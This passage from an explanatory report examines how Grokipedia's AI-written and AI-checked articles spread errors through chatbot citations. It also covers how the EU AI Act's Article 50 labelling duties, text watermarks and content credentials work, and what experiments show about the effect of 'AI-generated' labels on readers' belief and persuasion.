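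Grok both writes and checks Grokipedia's articles, so the checking has almost no independence. A model can still catch its own mistakes if it consults evidence instead of its memory. Saeed and Razniewski searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article under test could not influence the results. xAI hasn't disclosed what Grok consults. Grok did use outside documents when it reviewed the correction about Savage, but a person had found them first.

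### When chatbots cite the encyclopedia

An error on Grokipedia can reach people who never visit the site. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia. The count doesn't show how many of those answers were wrong.

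Grokipedia also uses people's conversations with Grok as sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to such conversations on the site, including one in the article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. In that conversation, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok ended its answer by describing the dirt as partly solid and partly speculative. The article included a claim from the answer without that warning. Such links are a tiny fraction of the site's citations, but each looks to a reader like an outside source.

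Together these make a loop:

1. Grok makes a statement in a conversation, and the user shares it.
2. Grok cites the conversation in an encyclopedia article.
3. Another company's chatbot cites the article.
4. Someone puts the chatbot's answer on a website, where Grok may find it at the next check or a developer may collect it as training data.

There is evidence for each of the first three steps separately, but none that traces a single claim through all three. By the fourth step, a person searching for confirmation would find several sources that agree but all derive from one unchecked sentence. Errors in protein databases spread in much the same way, except that the databases often record which entry a statement came from.

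Training is the least visible part of the loop. *Epistemic Substitution* notes that Wikipedia made up about 3% of the weighted training mix for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, so encyclopedias are ordinary training material. Triedman and Mantzarlis have put a nearly complete copy of the first Grokipedia online for researchers, and anyone collecting training data could find it. But xAI doesn't disclose Grok's training data, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a new model was trained on Grokipedia.

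Wikipedia's editors have blocked one route by deprecating Grokipedia as a source, which means they generally don't accept citations of it. A chatbot's developer could do the same.

### "Emergent facts"

In *What is a fact in the age of generative AI?*, Dierickx and colleagues (2026) argue that claims from language models need their own category. They start from three kinds of fact that fact-checkers deal with. Evidence-based facts correspond to something in the world. Interpretative facts come from discussion among people. Rule-based facts depend on an institution and its procedures, as a conviction depends on a court.

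On their account, a model's output fits none of these, because it recombines patterns from text, has no traceable origin and imitates the language of institutions without following their rules. They propose treating such outputs as "emergent facts", which are plausible, vary with the prompt and come from a process nobody can inspect. People would judge them on accuracy, verifiability, contextual relevance and consistency, instead of simply as true or false. Internal coherence is not enough, so validation has to come from outside the model.

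The proposal is purely theoretical, so it is worth trying out on an article. Adair's review of the one about his career in journalism supplies most of what the test needs:

| Indicator | "Bill Adair (journalist)" on Grokipedia |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Poor: 32 errors that the subject could identify |
| Verifiability | Mixed: many details come from Wikipedia or other websites, but the seven inventions have no source to find |
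| Contextual relevance | Poor: it explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times |
| Consistency | Poor: the site's other article gives the same man 19 years in minor league baseball |

The table is more helpful than "fact-checked by Grok", or than the single word "false" would be for an article that is mostly right. It also separates faults that need different remedies. An editor can fix the repetition without research, but has to investigate the award.

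The indicators work less well for individual claims. The claim that Adair won an award from Manhattan College is about a real person and a real college, and it is false because he never won the award. Adair did not need a new kind of fact to deal with it. Dierickx and colleagues are right that the model had no evidence for the claim, which leaves it unwarranted, but it is still an ordinary claim about the world. "Fabricated" describes it more exactly than "emergent fact", which also calls a false statement a fact.

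Consistency is also a risky indicator. Here two articles disagreed, which exposed a problem. If Grok had put the invented award in both, they would have agreed, and a chatbot that had read them might have agreed too. Agreement between model outputs should count in a claim's favour only to the extent that the outputs have independent sources.

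## Labels required by European law and their effect on readers

xAI chose the words "fact-checked by Grok" for itself, but the European Union now prescribes some labels by law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies to mark what their AI systems generate and, in some cases, to inform readers that a text is artificial.

### Two duties and an exemption

The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the current text of the law, which divides labelling duties between two groups. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as artificial. Deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally, must disclose that a text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on "matters of public interest". Other parts of the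 article cover chatbots, deepfakes and systems that recognise emotions.

Deployers don't have to disclose anything if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these terms. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and scientific developments that people may debate. In a human review, somebody with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and at least checks the facts. A spelling check, a cursory approval or a review by another AI system doesn't count, so Grok's fact-check wouldn't exempt an article. The exemption also lapses if an AI system substantially changes the text after the editor has approved it. The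 guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the law.

The guidelines exempt source code and very short outputs, such as single words, from the marking duty. A proof written in Lean therefore probably needs no mark, although an English explanation of it does. A protein name written by ProtNLM or a single word restored by Aeneas is probably too short to need one.

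### Dates and the code of practice

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, gave the providers of older systems four more months to start marking. MediaNews' *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści* (2026) sets out the timetable:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 applies, including the duty to disclose; new AI systems must mark their output |
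| 2 December 2026 | Systems that were on the market before 2 August must mark their output too |
| 2 February 2027 | Providers that signed the code of practice must make their watermark detectors work together |

Deployers do not have to label texts published before 2 August, but the duty applies if they generated a text before that date and publish it later. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

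Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code that independent experts wrote and the Commission has assessed as adequate. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed it (European Commission, 2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, including 56 that signed both. The providers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. xAI is not on the list, but the law applies to companies whether they sign or not.

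The code offers free icons for the visible label, which show the letters "AI" alone or with the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests in several EU countries, people noticed all the designs but better understood the ones with an added word. The icon goes at the top of a text or near its headline.

### Three texts under the rule

Suppose a newspaper has a language model summarise a reporter's article about a town council meeting. The summary makes three claims:

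1. The council voted to close two of the town's five libraries.
2. The closures will save €400,000 a year.
3. The mayor called the decision "painful but fair".

The vote is a retrieved claim because it is in the article. The saving is inferred, since the model calculated it by adding two figures from the article. The quotation is fabricated.

If the newspaper posts the summary without review, it must label it. The guidelines include almost the same example. The label applies equally to all three claims, so readers learn that a machine wrote them but not that the mayor never spoke those words.

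Suppose an editor compares the summary with the article, checks the addition and deletes the quotation, and the newspaper takes responsibility for the result. The newspaper may then publish the summary without a label. Readers get a more reliable text but less information about its origin, and the newspaper does not have to say that anyone checked it.

A scientific preprint is harder to classify. The AI Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their output. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't fit that description, but a specialised research system might. Even then, the duties apply again if people use its output for another purpose, which could include informing the public. A preprint is a published text because anyone can read it, but whether it informs the public on a matter of public interest depends on its subject. A paper on vaccine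 safety almost certainly does, while one on operators in Hilbert space may not.

The guidelines give academic peer review as an example of human review. A preprint hasn't been through that, but an author with the right expertise who examines the substance and takes responsibility for it seems to meet both conditions. The rule would then work out like this:

| Text | Visible label? |
|---|---|
| News summary that nobody reviewed | Yes |
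| The same summary after an editor's check | No |
| Generated preprint on vaccine safety that nobody reviewed | Probably |
| The same preprint after an expert author's check | Probably not |

A person who posts an AI-generated preprint in a purely personal capacity has no duty to label it, whatever its subject, but someone who posts one professionally may.

Disclosure under the code is "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content". The code also encourages providers to add details to a file, such as the name of the AI system and the time of generation, but these concern only the file's origin. A reader of the council summary could learn from them which model wrote it and when, but not which of the three claims to doubt.

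### How watermarks and content credentials work

A language model writes text word by word, and at many points several words would work equally well. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) explains that a watermarking program uses a secret key to shift the model's choices slightly towards some of these words. The text reads normally, but a detector with the key can find the resulting statistical pattern.

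A simplified calculation shows why the length of a text matters. Suppose a watermarking key marks half of the possible words at each point as favoured. About 50% of the words in ordinary text will then be favoured, compared with, say, 65% in watermarked text.

| Length of text | Favoured words in a typical watermarked text | Chance of at least that many in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 13 | About 13% |
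| 200 words | 130 | Less than 0.01% |

Twenty words are too few to show whether a text is watermarked, because one in eight ordinary texts would look the same. With 200 words, such a result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The code exempts texts of fewer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) from watermarking. The council summary and nearly all single citations are shorter than that.

A watermark in text is also easy to lose. Infostart notes that it largely disappears if someone lightly rewrites the text, translates it into another language and back, or runs it through an open model on their own computer. The code allows providers to restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, researchers and journalists, because the results can mislead. Ordinary readers may therefore be unable to check a text for a watermark.

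Content credentials work differently. They are signed records attached to a file, and the most widely used standard for them is C2PA, which companies developed together. In outline:

1. The program that creates or edits a file adds a record, for example that an AI system generated the file.
2. The program signs the record and the content with a private cryptographic key.
3. Other software checks the signature. The check fails if someone has changed the content since then without signing it again.

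Images, videos, PDFs and web pages can carry such a record, but plain text can't. Screenshots and copied paragraphs also lose the record. For files that can carry metadata, the code therefore asks providers to use both methods.

Neither watermarking nor signed metadata involves checking whether the content is true. A watermark may make a model more likely to choose "constructed" over "built", whether or not the date that follows is right. A valid signature shows who issued the record and that the file hasn't changed since, but a correctly signed PDF can still cite an invented court decision. A missing watermark is even less informative, because the text may come from a person, from a model that doesn't add watermarks, or from one that does but whose output somebody has rewritten.

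### Do people believe a labelled headline less?

The largest experiments on text labels used headlines. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed almost 2,000 Americans 16 news headlines, half of them true and half false. Each story had an original headline and a version by ChatGPT, and every participant saw a mixture of the two. Some participants saw no labels. Others saw labels on all or half of the AI headlines, and in one group half of the human headlines had AI labels too. Another group saw the label "false" on every false headline.

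On average, the AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points. The label "false" lowered them by 9.33 points, so readers didn't treat the two labels as equivalent. The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines, so it made readers a little more sceptical without helping them tell the two apart. Human-written headlines wrongly labelled as AI-generated lost about as much as correctly labelled AI headlines. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals.

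Altay and Gilardi looked for the reason in a second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain. They told some participants that "AI-generated" meant AI had only polished a journalist's text, and others that it meant AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. The label had no detectable effect in either group. It lowered ratings by about the same amount among participants who were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article and among those who got no explanation. People apparently assume that a labelled headline comes from a fully automatic process.

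That assumption is wrong about many newsrooms, where AI assists journalists. It is more accurate for text that must be labelled under Article 50, which exempts text that an editor has properly reviewed. But readers can't tell a legally required label from a voluntary one on reviewed text.

Altay and Gilardi also describe an experiment by Toff and Simon, in which people trusted full news articles with an AI label less but didn't rate them as less accurate. The loss was much smaller when the article listed the sources the AI had used, which, unlike an icon, give readers something to check.

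### Labels and persuasion

A label may affect whether people believe a headline without affecting whether an argument persuades them. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy, such as paying college athletes. Each person then read a message in favour of the policy, written by GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers randomly attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave no attribution.

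The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was almost the same with an AI label as with no label (a difference of 0.11 points, 95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). Support was 1.04 points lower with the AI label than with the human label, which could easily be chance. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was. About nine in ten people in the labelled groups believed the attribution they saw, so most had noticed the labels.

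These results don't show that labels fail to protect readers from false claims, because the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages beforehand. They had also called the model an "expert", which a European icon won't do. Other experiments have had different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI rather than a human as the author.

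The results may conflict because only some participants could compare labelled and unlabelled items. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, each person read one message. Altay and Gilardi showed participants a mixture, and cite an earlier study of headlines in which the AI label lowered scores by 1.9 points when people saw only one kind of label and by 3.63 points when they saw both. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. News sites in Europe will show readers such a mixture, so the headline experiments may better predict how those readers will respond.

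Another reason may be that an argument contains its own support. Readers can judge whether the reasons for paying athletes are good, whoever wrote them. A headline only states that something happened, so readers have to rely on the source. A written proof differs from a reported measurement in the same way, because readers can test the proof themselves.

Studies from 2026 suggest that the effect of labels on readers depends on the type of text. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words with a human label, an AI label or no author line. The labels made no reliable difference to how creative, original or enjoyable people found the story, but people thought the story labelled as human had taken much longer to write. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews several experiments in which AI labels on news lowered credibility or trust, in one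 case for both political and non-political topics. Readers know that fiction is invented, so they have less reason to care whether its author is reliable.

### Labels about process and labels about harm

A label can describe how content was made or warn that it may mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading.

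In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, although the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. The labels differed more clearly in their effect on people's willingness to share or like the post, which "Manipulated" and "False" lowered but "AI-generated" had no detectable effect on.

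In the second experiment, which combined the approaches, a label saying that the image was generated by AI and "could mislead people" reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. On average, the information about AI reduced belief by 0.18 and the warning by 0.14, with no sign that either strengthened the other's effect.

A warning about harm therefore works better than an AI label at stopping people from spreading a misleading post. But someone has to establish that the post is misleading before attaching the warning, whereas a provider can label everything its system generates without reading it. The experiments used only misleading images, so they didn't measure how much an AI label harms accurate content. People may also react differently to text, because a picture looks like direct evidence that something happened.

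### What unlabelled text gains

Labels can also affect items that don't have one. If fact-checkers mark some false stories as false but miss others, readers find the missed ones more believable. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, the effect persists when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

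Warnings that a story is false are known to change how readers rate unlabelled headlines, but this effect may not carry over to labels about a story's origin. Altay and Gilardi looked for it in both of their experiments on AI labels and found no significant change in the ratings of unlabelled headlines.

The European rule gives readers who know it a reason to trust unlabelled texts more. If every unreviewed AI text on a public matter had a label, an unlabelled text on such a matter would have been either written by a human or reviewed. Readers would be misled whenever a publisher ignored the rule or an individual not covered by it posted a generated text. Human authors can also be wrong, and their texts may not have been reviewed either.

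### The case for labels on synthetic content

Labels may be worth having even if they have only small effects on belief. In *Something AI Should Tell You*, the philosopher Sarah Fisher argues that labelling synthetic content in public forums is an essential first step against the risks it brings, and that social media platforms should enforce a duty to label. She appeals to people's epistemic interests (what they can come to know) and their expressive interests (their part in public discussion as speakers).

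The library closures can illustrate both problems. Suppose 300 comments appear under the council's announcement, and one person generated 280 of them. A councillor who takes them for the views of 300 residents will misjudge public opinion, and the 20 people who wrote their own comments will get little attention. Labels would help with both problems without anyone having to decide whether a comment was true. Origin matters so much here because each comment implies that a resident holds the view it expresses.

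An origin label is less precise for other kinds of claim. One objection is that it lowers readers' belief in true statements, as it did in Altay and Gilardi's experiments. This objection is stronger when the labelled text is more reliable. Experts rejected about a fifth of the statements they checked in Kosmos's reports, and a reader of similar text should probably be more cautious than a drop of under three points suggests. For an accurate account of a computer-checked proof, any drop is a mistake. The same icon could appear on both kinds of text, so no single reaction to it would be right for both.

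Google has warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false AI-generated content as false, and explaining what "AI-generated" means wherever that label appears.

### Review in name only

The exemption for reviewed text is sensible in principle. A fact-check by a competent person helps readers more than an icon, and editorial responsibility means that someone has to answer for mistakes. The European Commission's guidelines also say that contact details for the responsible person or organisation should be easy to find.

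But publishers have a reason to claim the exemption without properly checking the text. Readers trust labelled news somewhat less, and a quick approval takes less work. A publisher that does this breaks the rule as the guidelines interpret it, but neither readers nor regulators can easily tell from the finished text.

The European Commission's code requires only limited evidence of review. Most signatories need a written policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for review. Media companies that already follow professional standards can rely on their existing procedures. The code expressly doesn't require anyone to document the review of an individual text. This spares small publishers a lot of paperwork, but a publisher may have no record that anybody read a particular article. California's new rule for court filings is stricter in one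 respect, because a responsible lawyer must personally verify each citation.

The description of staff and procedures can at least expose an implausible claim of human review. Suppose a website publishes 400 generated summaries a day and employs two editors to review them. If each works eight hours without a break, they have an average of 2 minutes and 24 seconds per summary, which is hardly enough to compare it with the original article and check the figures. A regulator could conclude that many of the reviews were nominal, but couldn't tell which summaries had received a real one.
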